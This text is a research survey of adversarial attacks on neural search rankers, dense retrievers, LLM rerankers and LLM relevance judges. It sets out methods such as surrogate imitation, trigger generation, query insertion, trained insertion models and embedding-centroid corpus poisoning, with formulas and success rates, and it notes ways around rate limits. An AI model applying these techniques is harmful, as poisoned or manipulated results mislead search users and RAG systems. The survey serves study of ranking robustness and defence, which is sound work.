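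Rerankers without a prompt were affected too. Under Electra, a BERT-style cross-encoder, adding "relevant:" raised passages by only 6.9 positions, but "important" raised them by 25.6 and "pertinent" by 30.1. These words seem to act as general signs of relevance even when they have no special role in the model's input. Under TAS-B and ColBERT, which encode queries and passages separately, "relevant:" raised passages by about five positions. Under BM25, it lowered them by 22 positions because it made them longer without matching the query.

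Parry and colleagues also asked ChatGPT and Alpaca, a small open model, to work the prompt words into natural sentences. This hid the attack better but removed most of its effect. On the base model, the rewritten passages rose by an average of at most 3 positions.

### Newer rerankers

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested Wang and colleagues' global tokens or Parry and colleagues' prompt words on newer rerankers. Recent studies have mostly optimized new strings for new targets. For example, *Topic-FlipRAG* (2025) extends the topic-wide approach to RAG by optimizing one trigger over all of a topic's queries. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) optimizes text that promotes a product in an LLM reranker's list.

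LLM rerankers also process documents and prompt text together, so they could have the weakness that Parry and colleagues set out to test. Research on these models has focused more on explicit instructions hidden in documents, as in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). It is hard to predict from the monoT5 results how a larger model would respond to single words, because the largest version resisted "relevant:" but was the only one in which "important" moved documents by more than a few places.

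## Attacking a ranker through an imitation of it

Song et al. and Wang et al. could compute gradients because they had the ranker's weights. The owner of a commercial search engine has no reason to publish these, but an attacker can train a surrogate on the engine's rankings, as PRADA does. PRADA still tests every synonym on the real ranker, so it can work with a mediocre surrogate. An attacker can also make all the edits on the surrogate and submit only the finished document to the real engine. This works only if the attack transfers, meaning that edits chosen to raise the document's rank under the surrogate also raise it under the real ranker.

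### Why similar rankings can hide different gradients

The surrogate learns from the order of ordinary documents, and two models can produce the same order using different parts of the text. Suppose that in every document the attacker has seen, the title contains as many query words as the first sentence. A ranker that scores only titles and a ranker that scores only first sentences would produce identical rankings, but their gradients would point to different parts of the text. If the surrogate scores titles and the real engine scores first sentences, adding query words to the title will raise the document's score on the surrogate but not on the engine.

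Real rankers are more complicated, but the same problem arises. An imitation that matches the engine on existing pages may not match it on the strange texts that an attack produces.

### How *Order-Disorder* copies a ranker

Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Order-Disorder*, imitated two rerankers trained on MS MARCO, BERT-Large and MiniLM. (This is a different team from the one behind the topic-wide attack.) Their surrogate is a smaller BERT cross-encoder that learns from pairs of passages. For a query, they take passage i and a lower-ranked passage j from the target's results. The surrogate gives each passage two numbers, written together as s, and training minimizes

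L = −y · log softmax(s_i − s_j)

The softmax turns the difference between the two passages into a probability that i belongs above j, and y marks the correct answer. Each pair also appears in reverse as an example of the wrong order. The attacker needs no relevance scores or human judgments.

Liu and colleagues built the training data from the target's results for 6,980 MS MARCO queries. For each query, they used the top 25 passages and four others chosen at random, which gave about 400 pairs per query and 2.7 million in total. Using 1,000 pairs per query brought no clear improvement, possibly because the extra pairs were too easy.

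Before the imitation began, they trained the surrogate to rank passages for Natural Questions, a set of Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. The finished surrogate shared 77.0% of its top ten results with MiniLM. This is about as high as one could expect, since two copies of the same model trained with different random seeds shared only 75.3%. Starting with MS MARCO's training data instead did no better, so the attacker didn't need the data the target was trained on. Skipping the initial training lowered the overlap to between 71% and 73%.

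The surrogate's architecture is closer to BERT-Large's than to MiniLM's, yet the surrogate shared only 71.3% of its top ten with BERT-Large. Liu and colleagues suggest that the quality of the target's rankings matters more than a similar architecture, though they tested only two targets.

### Building the PAT trigger

The second half of the method, Pairwise Anchor-based Trigger generation (PAT), writes a six-word trigger to put at the front of a passage. It uses the three highest-ranked passages as an anchor and looks for a trigger that the surrogate would rank above them.

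PAT writes the trigger from left to right. At each position, a language model proposes likely next words, and the surrogate's gradient shifts these predictions towards words that should raise the score. Words from the anchor and the 200 words that the surrogate considers closest to the query get an extra boost. PAT then scores each possible continuation as

relevance + 0.1 × log-probability + 0.8 × continuity

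Relevance is the surrogate's score for the trigger, the log-probability comes from the language model, and continuity is another model's estimate of how likely the trigger is to belong with the passage. The method keeps the ten best partial triggers and repeats this for the next word.

Liu and colleagues tested PAT on the five lowest-ranked of 1,000 passages for each of 100 queries. The table compares each trigger's effect on the surrogate, the model that the surrogate imitates, and the other target.

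| Triggers built on | Tested on | Shared top ten | Reached the top 100 | Rose | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of MiniLM | The imitation itself | – | 25.8% | 96.0% | 486 |
| Imitation of MiniLM | MiniLM | 77.0% | 15.2% | 92.2% | 373 |
| Imitation of MiniLM | BERT-Large | 68.6% | 19.4% | 47.2% | 316 |
| Imitation of BERT-Large | The imitation itself | – | 22.0% | 96.2% | 472 |
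| Imitation of BERT-Large | BERT-Large | 71.3% | 21.6% | 93.8% | 417 |
| Imitation of BERT-Large | MiniLM | 68.4% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 269 |

The agreement between an imitation's rankings and the real model's was a poor guide to how well attacks transferred. The imitation of MiniLM was the closer copy, but its triggers were about two-fifths less successful at reaching the top 100 on the real model. Triggers from the imitation of BERT-Large lost almost none of their success. Attacking MiniLM through an imitation of a different model cut the share in the top 100 from 15.2% to 6.0%, although the overlap in rankings fell by less than nine percentage points. The same mismatch against BERT-Large hardly changed this share but halved the success rate, which is difficult to explain.

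Imitation still helps. With the imitation as the surrogate, 10.2% of the passages reached MiniLM's top 50, compared with 2.4% when Liu and colleagues used a similar model trained only on MS MARCO.

The fluency terms make the attack less effective. Without them, 33.4% of passages reached the top 100 under MiniLM and 40.0% under BERT-Large. (The paper's introduction reports that triggers raise nearly 98% of passages and take nearly 40% into the top 100, but these figures match the versions without the full constraints.) Pasting in the query took about 90% of passages into the top 100 under both models. But three judges took 70% of PAT's passages for normal text, compared with 10% of those with the query pasted in and 12% of those with triggers made without the fluency terms.

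PAT's triggers worked about as well at the end of a passage (17.2% reached MiniLM's top 100) as at the start (15.2%). An operator who checks only the opening words would therefore miss triggers placed at the end.

### Combining several kinds of edit

PRADA changes single words, and PAT adds a phrase. *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, 2024) uses a program to choose among edits to words, phrases and sentences.

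One network uses the surrogate's gradients to mark which parts of a document to attack and what kind of edit to use. Existing methods, including PRADA and PAT, then write a replacement for each marked part. A second network applies the replacements one at a time until it has changed 25 words. The networks learn by reinforcement learning, with a penalty of 1 for any edit that lowers the surrogate's score. Otherwise the reward is

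(rise in score ÷ words changed) + 0.2 × (similarity + fluency)

ChatGPT rates the last two terms from 0 to 1. Dividing by the number of words stops the program from always choosing long edits.

Restricting each document to one kind of edit removed most of the benefit. Against BERT, the share of bottom-ranked documents that reached the top ten fell from 36.9% to 23.9%. Removing ChatGPT's ratings made the altered documents look less natural. Judges took 58% of them for untouched documents, compared with 87% for the full method and 90% for the originals.

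The queries used to train the surrogate also mattered. When Liu and colleagues replaced the MS MARCO queries with Natural Questions queries, the surrogate's ranking quality fell by 25.7%, and the attack became weaker but still worked. In *Order-Disorder*, by contrast, the attacker only started with Natural Questions, then queried the target with searches similar to the target's training queries. Someone attacking a real engine would have to guess what its users search for. The number of queries also matters, as Chen and colleagues found when they gave PRADA's surrogate only 200.

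### Doing without a surrogate

A language model can replace the surrogate. In *Attack-in-the-Chain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 or the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to act as a search optimization specialist and improve a page over five rounds.

In each round, the method samples 20 pages that rank above the target document, with a strong preference for those near the top. The language model picks the five that it considers most useful as guides. For each guide, it rewrites the target document using phrases from that page, and the attacker checks the rank of all five versions and keeps the best. The number of words it may change is

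25 × (current rank − guide's rank) ÷ original rank

When a page starts in 98th place and its guide is in third, the attack can change about 24 words. Once the page has reached 20th place, with a guide in second, the attack can change only about five.

The next table compares this method with the multi-granular attack. Both papers used the same baselines and 1,000 MS MARCO queries, with lists of 100 documents. RankLLM is a reranker trained on ChatGPT's orderings. The figures are the shares of documents that reached the top ten.

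| | BERT, from 30th–60th | BERT, from the last five | RankLLM, from 30th–60th | RankLLM, from the last five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query words pasted in | 84.3% | 23.6% | 79.4% | 19.7% |
| PRADA | 69.3% | 9.6% | 60.9% | 6.7% |
| PAT | 78.1% | 18.3% | 72.1% | 14.9% |
| Multi-granular edits | 90.2% | 36.9% | 85.8% | 34.3% |
| Attack-in-the-Chain, Llama 3 | 92.3% | 34.0% | 82.9% | 27.9% |
| Attack-in-the-Chain, GPT-3.5 | 94.9% | 39.1% | 87.5% | 31.6% |

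For documents from the bottom of the list, the two newer methods clearly beat the crude trick of pasting in query words. PRADA and PAT do worse than that trick in every column.

These numbers need some caution. PRADA does far better here than in the tests by Chen and colleagues and by Bigdeli and colleagues, where at most 3.5% of passages reached the top ten, so comparisons across papers mean little. Some of the averages in *Attack-in-the-Chain* also can't be right. It reports an average rise of 44.5 places under BERT for documents drawn at random from positions 30 to 60, but these start at about 45th on average, so they would end up above first place. Its baseline results for BERT on the TREC 2019 queries are identical to those that the multi-granular paper gives for ClueWeb09, a different collection, so at least one of these sets is probably a mistake.

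The documents altered by the method were hard to distinguish from the originals. Their average perplexity was 38.3, lower than the originals' 43.8, so a filter for improbable text would be of little use. But some of the edits change what the page claims. For example, GPT-3.5 inserted phrases about treatments and drugs into a page about where headaches occur, and the page rose from 98th to second for a query about medication for tension headaches.

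Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *EMPRA*, went a step further and avoided querying the target for feedback on each edit. Their attack takes a sentence from the target document and an anchor, which can be the query, the top-ranked document or a sentence from it. It moves the sentence's vector E towards the anchor's vector A in small steps:

E ← E + η · clip(∇cos(E, A), −ε, ε)

The gradient of the cosine similarity gives the direction of each step, η sets its size, and clipping limits how much one step can change any coordinate. After each step, another model turns the vector back into text. The attack then tries the new sentences at every position in the document and keeps the version with the best combination of coherence and relevance. An ordinary ranker trained on public data scores the relevance, so the attacker still relies on a substitute for the target ranker, but not one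 trained to imitate it.

Bigdeli and colleagues report that EMPRA moved almost 96% of passages ranked between 51st and 100th into the top ten, along with 65% of those in the last five of 1,000. In *Order-Disorder*, by contrast, a model that had not imitated the target produced very weak triggers. The results probably differ because PAT searches for words that exploit one model's gradients, while EMPRA adds a sentence close in meaning to the query or to a good result. Most rankers would reward such a sentence, so the attack transfers more easily, but its success is weaker evidence that the ranker has made a mistake.

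### Getting past a dense retriever

All the attacks so far assume that the document is already on the reranker's candidate list. To get past a dense retriever, a document must compete with millions of others instead of 100 or 1,000.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried existing reranker attacks on this task in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models* and found them less effective than pasting in query words. They attribute this to the model's design, since changing a few words can greatly affect a cross-encoder's score but may barely move a dense retriever's vector for the whole document. This explanation is plausible, but the result is not good evidence for it, because PRADA and PAT were also less effective than pasted query words against rerankers in the group's later tests.

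Their alternative, MCARA, first trains a surrogate retriever on the output of the full search system. It treats the first few results as relevant, the rest as hard negatives, and results for other queries as easy negatives. The attack then clusters the retrieved documents by topic and represents the target document from the viewpoint of each cluster. A contrastive loss pulls each representation towards its cluster and pushes it away from similar documents that the retriever did not return. As in PRADA, the gradient of the loss determines which words to replace with synonyms.

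*SentAttack* makes larger changes. Its attacker sees only ten results per query, too few to show which documents narrowly missed the list. To find more, it submits each of the ten documents as a new query, which returns up to 100 further documents for training the surrogate. The attack then clusters documents related to the target query and picks five representative ones. It appends each of these to a copy of the target document and replaces words with synonyms to minimize

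0.4 × ‖E(d) − c‖² + 0.6 × (1 − cos(E(d), E(q)))

Here E(d) and E(q) are the surrogate's vectors for the altered document and the query, and c is the vector of the appended document. The first term keeps the combined text close to a document that the retriever already ranks highly, while the second moves it closer to the query.

The attack was tested on MS MARCO documents for 300 queries. The table shows the share of these documents that entered the retriever's top ten, by original position.

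| | From 101–200 | From 201–1,000 | From beyond 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query words pasted in | 37.8% | 27.2% | 15.1% |
| PRADA | 28.4% | 18.5% | 11.2% |
| PAT | 26.5% | 13.7% | 7.9% |
| MCARA | 43.5% | 28.1% | 24.4% |
| SentAttack, synonyms only | 47.2% | 32.8% | 15.6% |
| SentAttack, appended document only | 27.4% | 15.8% | 4.5% |
| SentAttack, both | 55.4% | 51.9% | 34.9% |

PRADA and SentAttack with synonyms alone both replace words with synonyms, but the one that optimizes the document's vector does much better, which supports designing attacks for retrievers. Appending a relevant document achieves surprisingly little by itself, possibly because the original text still strongly influences the single vector.

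Direct access to the retriever improved the attack only slightly over using the surrogate. On a mixed set of documents, 35.2% entered the top ten with the surrogate and 38.8% with the retriever's own gradients.

Most of these gains disappeared when a reranker reordered the retriever's first 100 documents. Only 13.5% of the altered documents in the easiest group and 4.9% in the hardest finished in the top ten. In the hardest group, 57.5% of the altered documents had reached the first 100. If the 4.9% is a share of only those documents, fewer than 3% of the whole group would have reached the top ten. An attack on a real search system with a reranker would probably need to optimize for both the retriever and the reranker at once.

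### Queries, rate limits and real search engines

Rate limits alone are unlikely to prevent imitation. At one query every ten seconds, an attacker could send the 6,980 queries used in *Order-Disorder* in under 20 hours, and could spread them across several accounts or over several weeks. After that, PAT builds its triggers without contacting the engine again.

Attacks that check edited documents are limited instead by indexing delays. *Attack-in-the-Chain* reports an average of 25 queries to the target per document, compared with 74.8 for PAT and 218.4 for PRADA. But each query tests a new version of the page, so on the web the attacker has to wait for the engine to fetch it, as with PRADA. Even if the attacker publishes each round's five versions as separate pages, the attack must wait for five rounds of indexing. EMPRA avoids this delay, and so would an attacker who can get a retriever's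 vectors directly from an embedding service.

SentAttack submits whole documents as queries, which may work on a RAG system that accepts long inputs, but many search boxes would truncate them. The attack also needs 11 searches to collect the training documents for one query, which an operator could notice.

The researchers tested all six attacks on research models and public datasets, not on a deployed engine. Liu and colleagues say they deliberately avoided exposing failures in real systems. A commercial engine may also rank pages by their links, clicks and age. A surrogate trained only on text would fit the effects of these signals to the words on the page, so its gradients could point to edits that don't change the page's rank.

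## Inserting query text or unrelated content

In several of the comparisons so far, pasting query words into a document worked about as well as attacks that needed a surrogate or many rank checks. An attacker can add the query to an unrelated passage to make it look relevant, or copy a passage that already ranks well and add an unrelated sentence, such as an advertisement, for its readers to see.

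In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) tested both kinds of insertion on five dense retrievers, four rerankers and two LLM judges. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade how relevant a passage is to a query, here from 0 to 3. Researchers use these judges as a cheap replacement for human assessors, and can also train new rankers on their grades.

The attacker adds a single passage and needs no access to the model. The retrievers rank this passage against the whole MS MARCO passage collection, while the rerankers rank it only against BM25's top 100. The queries come from the 2019 and 2020 TREC tests.

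### Adding the query to an irrelevant passage

For each query, Tamber and Lin took five random passages and five scrambled ones, which are strings of random words of the same length. They put the query at the start of each passage one to three times. The table shows how often the resulting passage ranked first.

| | Random passage, query once | Random passage, three times | Scrambled text, query once | Scrambled text, three times |
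|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base (retriever) | 0.4% | 17.5% | 2.3% | 43.5% |
| BGE-large (retriever) | 0.0% | 12.0% | 3.5% | 38.6% |
| MiniLM (reranker) | 13.0% | 24.7% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| monoT5-base (reranker) | 7.6% | 29.3% | 10.5% | 32.8% |
| monoT5-large (reranker) | 4.5% | 27.2% | 16.7% | 39.0% |

Repeating the query makes a large difference, especially for the retrievers. With three copies of the query, about three-quarters of the scrambled passages reached the top five under both BGE-base and monoT5-large. Most of the models, though not MiniLM, ranked scrambled text higher than real passages. Tamber and Lin suggest that the query words have more influence on the score when there is no coherent context around them.

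The larger models were not consistently safer. BGE-large was slightly less vulnerable to repeated queries than BGE-base, but monoT5-large was more vulnerable than monoT5-base in scrambled text.

The attack still works, but less well, when the attacker knows only the main words of a query. Three copies of the keywords in scrambled text took first place in 18.4% of trials on BGE-base and 20.2% on monoT5-large. Position also matters. Under monoT5-large, 25.6% of random passages reached the top five with one copy of the query at the start, but only 1.9% did with it at the end.

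A passage with three copies of the query would probably also rank high enough in BM25 to reach a reranker, but Tamber and Lin didn't test this. They found that many of the same passages succeeded against both BGE-large and monoT5-large, so a single passage may get through both a dense first stage and a reranker.

The type of query also has a large effect. In the SciFact and Climate-FEVER datasets, the queries are claims to check. When one copy of the claim was added to the start of a random passage, monoT5-large ranked that passage first in 85.2% of trials on SciFact and 98.9% on Climate-FEVER, compared with under 5% on the TREC queries. A likely reason is that a copied claim looks like a statement on the subject, whereas a copied question doesn't look like an answer.

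### Adding unrelated text to a relevant passage

For the second attack, Tamber and Lin took the passage that each model scored highest for a query, inserted a random sentence from another passage and added the altered copy to the collection. MS MARCO passages average 3.5 sentences, so an extra sentence is a substantial addition.

| | Ranked first, sentence at start | Ranked first, sentence at end | Top five, sentence at start | Top five, sentence at end |
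|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 8.7% | 10.7% | 56.3% | 76.3% |
| E5, fine-tuned (retriever) | 9.9% | 23.1% | 66.4% | 83.7% |
| monoT5-base | 0.4% | 16.7% | 57.3% | 96.9% |
| monoT5-large | 0.0% | 1.4% | 42.1% | 88.0% |
| RankT5 (reranker) | 7.2% | 14.2% | 74.4% | 97.3% |

The altered copy ranks first only if it outscores the original, in which case the random sentence has apparently raised its score, which is hard to justify. The top-five figures are less surprising, since a copy of the best passage would rank second if the extra sentence had no effect. They still matter in practice because the attacker's message appears near the top of the results.

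Adding more unrelated text lowers a document's ranking. When Tamber and Lin added two unrelated sentences at the start instead of one, the share of altered documents that monoT5-base ranked in the top five fell from 57.3% to 34.8%.

An attacker can also generate a relevant passage instead of copying one. Tamber and Lin had GPT-4o write a relevant passage of about 100 words for each query, then put a random sentence in front of it. These passages ranked first in 35.7% of trials on BGE-large and 25.2% on monoT5-large. Part of the improvement over copied passages may come from having no clean original to compete with. The attacker has to guess the query but doesn't need to know which passages rank well for it.

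Tamber and Lin also replaced the random sentences with potentially hateful ones of similar length from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated hate speech. All nine retrievers and rerankers placed the hateful versions in the top five more often than the random ones. BGE-large, for example, placed 79.4% of the hateful versions there, compared with 70.1% of the random ones.

The LLM judges behaved differently from the rankers. GPT-4o almost never gave a high grade to an irrelevant passage with the query added, however often the query appeared. But it gave a perfect score to 53.2% of relevant passages with one random sentence at the start, and to 55.7% with two. With one sentence at the end instead, the figure fell to 30.6%, the opposite of the pattern in the rankers. Llama 3.1, a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters, gave a perfect score to only 22.6% of the passages with one sentence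 at the start.

GPT-4o gave 97.9% of these passages a score of at least 2, but this figure overstates the problem. The grading instructions allow a 2 when the answer is "hidden amongst extraneous information", which fairly describes a good passage with a stray sentence. Only the scores of 3 clearly break the instructions, which reserve that score for passages "dedicated to the query".

GPT-4o can take the stray sentences into account when instructed to. Tamber and Lin added an instruction not to give a perfect score of 3 to passages with completely unrelated content. On the 2019 queries, the share of perfect scores fell from 42.5% to 9.8%, averaged over different positions and numbers of sentences. The new prompt also increased GPT-4o's average error against human grades on ordinary passages from 0.56 to 0.64 points.

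### Why two studies of LLM judges disagree

In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about query words. They compared the grades of nine language models with those of human assessors on 4,222 passages from the 2021 and 2022 TREC tests. Most of the models were more generous than the assessors, who judged 33% of the passages relevant. GPT-4 with a basic prompt judged 53% relevant, and Cohere's Command-R+ judged 84% relevant.

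Passages that the models wrongly accepted tended to contain many of the query's words. For GPT-4, they contained 80% of the query words on average, compared with 74% in the passages it correctly accepted and 69% in those it correctly rejected. This is only a correlation, so Alaofi and colleagues also inserted query words into random and non-relevant passages. They report that the insertions strongly influenced the models' grades, even when the rest of the passage was unrelated to the query.

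The disagreement is probably due more to the choice of models than to the prompt, since Tamber and Lin took their prompt from the three that Alaofi and colleagues tested. Alaofi and colleagues included several older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4, while Tamber and Lin used only Llama 3.1 and a later version of GPT-4o. Even in Alaofi and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o had one of the lowest acceptance rates, between 32% and 41% of passages depending on the prompt.

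The passages also differed. Tamber and Lin added queries to random or scrambled text, which is easy to recognize as irrelevant, while the non-relevant passages in the other study were probably closer to the topic. In another experiment, Tamber and Lin added the query to passages that GPT-4o had scored 2, and GPT-4o raised 46.0% of them to 3 and lowered about 6%. GPT-4o therefore seems to resist query words in nonsense but not in partly relevant passages. Neither study varied the models and the passages separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the difference in results.

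### Where unrelated text costs the least

An advertiser who adds a sentence to a relevant page wants the page to keep its rank. Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly (2024), in *Exploiting Positional Bias for Query-Agnostic Generative Content in Search*, measured how far passages fall in the ranking depending on where the text is inserted. They took BM25's top 100 passages for each TREC query from 2019 and inserted text relevant only to some other query. The table shows how many places the altered passages fell on average.

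| | BM25 | ColBERT | monoT5 | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the passage | 18.1 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 13.6 |
| In the middle | 18.1 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| After the passage | 18.1 | −0.3 | 1.9 | 4.9 |

BM25 ignores word order, so the penalty is the same wherever the text is inserted. All three neural models penalized the text less than BM25 did, especially at the end. Under ColBERT, passages with unrelated text at the end rose slightly. A fall of two places also fits Tamber and Lin's results, since a passage that starts at the top would still be in the top five.

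Parry and colleagues call their explanation "attention bleed-through". In a transformer, the vector for each word depends on the words around it, so relevant text may make the text after it look more relevant. If t₁ is more relevant to the query q than t₀, they predict that

S(q, t₁ followed by t₀) > S(q, t₀ followed by t₁)

where S is the model's score. In a second test, they placed the text directly before or after the sentence most similar to the query. As predicted, it cost less after this sentence, with monoT5 lowering the passage by 3.0 places instead of 6.9. However, the same result would occur if the models simply gave more weight to whatever comes first, so the experiment doesn't confirm the explanation.

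The wording of the advertisement also affects how far the passage falls in the ranking. Parry and colleagues asked Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 to write a sentence that promoted a country or a product, such as a brand of vodka, using important words from the target passage. These sentences lowered the passage's rank less than fixed promotional sentences taken from rejected Wikipedia edits. The attacker doesn't need to know the query, because the sentence is based only on the passage. Tamber and Lin object that such rewriting often dilutes the message by forcing a connection to the original text.

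### Writing a sentence that connects query and document

Pasted queries are effective but easy to notice. Chen and colleagues, whose tests of PRADA came up earlier, developed an attack called IDEM that hides the connection to the query in a fluent sentence. It has two steps:

1. The attack places the query before the target document with a gap between them, and BART, a language model trained to fill in missing text, writes a sentence for the gap. Sampling repeatedly gives up to 500 sentences of at most 12 words.
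2. The attack tries each sentence at every sentence boundary in the document and keeps the version with the highest value of

α × coherence + (1 − α) × relevance

A BERT model estimates coherence, which is how well the new sentence follows from the text before it and leads into the text after it. A surrogate ranker scores relevance. Chen and colleagues set α to 0.5 for passages ranked 51st to 100th and to 0.1 for the last five of 1,000, which need a bigger increase in relevance.

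The surrogate only chooses among finished sentences, so it doesn't have to be a close copy of the target. The table shows the results on MiniLM with a good surrogate. The perplexity figures are for passages from positions 51 to 100, and the last column is the share of passages that two human judges considered normal.

| | Reached top ten, from 51–100 | Reached top ten, from last five | Perplexity | Judged normal |
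|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | – | – | 37.3 | 69% |
| Query pasted at the start | 86.9% | 47.8% | 45.4 | 36% |
| Wang and colleagues' trigger | 81.3% | 61.5% | 107.9 | 50% |
| PAT | 30.6% | 6.2% | 50.9 | 55% |
| IDEM, 500 sentences | 87.4% | 54.3% | 36.4 | 64% |

For the middle group, IDEM barely improves on pasting in the query, so its main benefit is that people are less likely to notice it. That benefit is somewhat uncertain because the human test was so small.

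IDEM depended much less on the surrogate than the other optimized attacks did. With a surrogate trained only on Natural Questions, it still moved 65.3% of the middle group into the top ten, compared with 2.7% for PAT. Chen and colleagues argue that IDEM is hard to detect because it can insert a sentence anywhere. But with a good surrogate and 100 candidate sentences, it put about 84% of its inserted sentences at the start of the document.

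### Training a language model to write the insertion

CRAFT, the attack that Bigdeli and colleagues introduced in *Led to Mislead*, trains a large language model in three stages to write these sentences.

In the first, Qwen3-32B, an open model, receives a query, a target passage and the five highest-ranked passages, and writes candidate sentences. The attack inserts these at different positions in the target passage and checks how MiniLM, the ranker under attack, ranks the result. If no candidate moves the passage into the top ten, Qwen3 revises the best ones for up to five rounds. The sentences must include at least five key terms from the query or the top passages, but they may not contain the query or answer it directly. This rule makes the attack a better test of the ranker, because the added sentence isn't supposed to give users the information they wanted.

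Bigdeli and colleagues kept only the strongest examples, in which a passage from positions 51 to 100 reached the top ten or one from the last five reached the top 50. This left examples for 875 of 1,000 queries. In the second stage, they trained two other language models on the examples for 800 of those queries to reproduce the successful sentences.

The third stage uses direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. The better sentence, s⁺, is the one that took the passage highest within the top ten. The worse one, s⁻, is the best of those that missed it. Training minimizes

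L = −log σ(β [log π(s⁺) − log π(s⁻)])

π is the probability that the model assigns to a sentence, given the query and the passages. σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write s⁺ than s⁻. Choosing a near miss for s⁻ makes the model learn small differences instead of only avoiding bad sentences.

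In the version based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this stage raised the share of middle-group passages in the top ten from 25.6% to 44.5%. The next table compares that version with earlier attacks on MiniLM, using the share of passages that reached the top ten.

| | MS MARCO, from 51–100 | MS MARCO, from last five | TREC 2019, from 51–100 | TREC 2019, from last five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
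| IDEM | 32.1% | 8.3% | 63.9% | 26.2% |
| Attack-in-the-Chain | 34.5% | 12.2% | 64.8% | 35.0% |
| EMPRA | 43.5% | 10.7% | 78.7% | 44.2% |
| CRAFT | 44.5% | 22.2% | 79.5% | 56.9% |

CRAFT clearly leads for passages from the bottom of the list but has almost no lead over EMPRA for the middle group. It also adds less text, about 20 tokens per passage on MS MARCO compared with EMPRA's 30.

IDEM did far worse here than in its own paper, where 87.4% of the middle group reached the top ten under the same ranker. The choice of queries may explain part of the gap. For 125 of the 200 MS MARCO test queries, the first stage of CRAFT had produced no example strong enough to keep, so the test set was unusually difficult. Bigdeli and colleagues also did not test the simplest baseline, which is to paste the query into the passage. That baseline nearly matched IDEM in Chen and colleagues' tests, so it is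 unclear whether CRAFT moves passages further up the ranking than an attack that needs no training.

CRAFT's sentences transferred to other kinds of ranker. Under RankZephyr, the LLM reranker on which PRADA's edits mostly failed, 88.7% of the middle group rose and 19.0% reached the top ten. But the attack may need more access than Bigdeli and colleagues suggest. They write that the trained model doesn't have to query the target again, but their published procedure uses the target to rank every candidate passage, then keeps the best. An attacker without this feedback would probably get weaker results.

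### One score for the whole passage

A ranking model gives each passage a single relevance score, which does not measure how much of the passage is relevant. Adding a few words from the query can raise the score of a passage that is otherwise nonsense, and a passage that contains a good answer can keep a high score after an unrelated sentence is added. In both cases, the reader, or the language model in a RAG system, receives the whole passage.

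The training data probably contributes to this. MS MARCO's labels apply to whole passages, so a ranker learns to place passages with an answer above those without one. Training rarely contrasts an answer with the same answer plus an advertisement, and so gives the ranker little signal that the second is worse.

Scoring each sentence separately would not easily solve this. If the ranker used only the highest sentence score, an attacker could surround one high-scoring sentence with any amount of other text without lowering the passage's score. Averaging the scores would penalize unrelated additions, but also legitimate passages that answer the question in one sentence and give background in the rest.

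## Passages optimized to sit near many queries in embedding space

Pasting a query into a passage mainly helps the passage rank for that one query. A spammer would gain more from a passage that appears for hundreds of different searches, including ones nobody has made yet. A dense retriever will return a passage for all of those searches if the passage's single vector is close enough to the vector of each query.

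In the corpus-poisoning attack that Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2023, the attacker first calculates a target vector for the adversarial passage, then searches for text whose vector is close to it.

### The best position for one passage

Suppose an attacker has a sample of n queries and wants a passage p with the highest possible average similarity to them. If E(q) and E(p) are the vectors of a query and the passage, the average dot product is

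(1/n) Σ E(q) · E(p) = c · E(p), where c = (1/n) Σ E(q)

The vector c is the average, or centroid, of the query vectors. The two sides are equal because averaging n dot products gives the same number as taking one dot product with the average. Among all passage vectors of a given length, the one that points in the same direction as c has the highest average score. The attacker can therefore optimize a passage against c alone instead of against thousands of separate queries.

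Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how this works. Queries at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have their centroid at (0.8, 0.4). The cosine between the centroid and each query is 0.894, so a passage there would be close to both. A third query at (−0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of −0.18 with this centroid. If the attacker includes the third query in the average, the centroid moves to about (0.33, 0.53), and its cosines with the three queries become 0.53, 1.00 and 0.36. A passage there would match the second query almost perfectly but be much further from the first.

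The embeddings of queries about one topic tend to point in similar directions, while those of all the queries a search engine receives point in many. One passage can therefore sit near many of the queries on a topic but only a small share of all queries. To reach more of them, Zhong and colleagues group the queries with k-means, a standard clustering method, and write one passage for the centroid of each group.

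Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) prove in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* that finding the best grouping is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Of the approximations they compared, k-means usually worked best, even against methods that had access to the search engine's documents.

The average is also only a proxy for the attacker's goal of reaching the top ten for many queries. A passage reaches the top ten for a query if it outscores the passage currently in tenth place, and a wider margin brings no extra benefit. In the example, suppose the tenth-placed passages for the first two queries have cosines of 0.92. A passage at the centroid would miss both lists, while a passage at (1, 0) would get onto one. Ben-Tov and Sharif use the average anyway because an attacker who can't see the collection doesn't know these thresholds. In their tests, passages closer to the centroid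 did appear for more queries.

Under a retriever that uses the dot product, an attacker can gain by making the passage's vector longer as well as by pointing it in the right direction. Doubling (0.8, 0.4) to (1.6, 0.8) doubles its dot product with the query (1, 0) from 0.8 to 1.6, but leaves the cosine at 0.894 because the cosine divides by the lengths of both vectors. Extra length helps only with queries in roughly the same direction. For the query (−0.6, 0.8), the same doubling lowers the dot product from −0.16 to −0.32.

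### Finding text for that position

An attacker can submit only text, and no simple formula turns a vector back into words. Zhong and colleagues search for suitable text with HotFlip's gradient estimate. If e is the vector of the current token, e′ the vector of a possible replacement and g the gradient of the similarity with respect to e, then

new similarity ≈ old similarity + (e′ − e) · g

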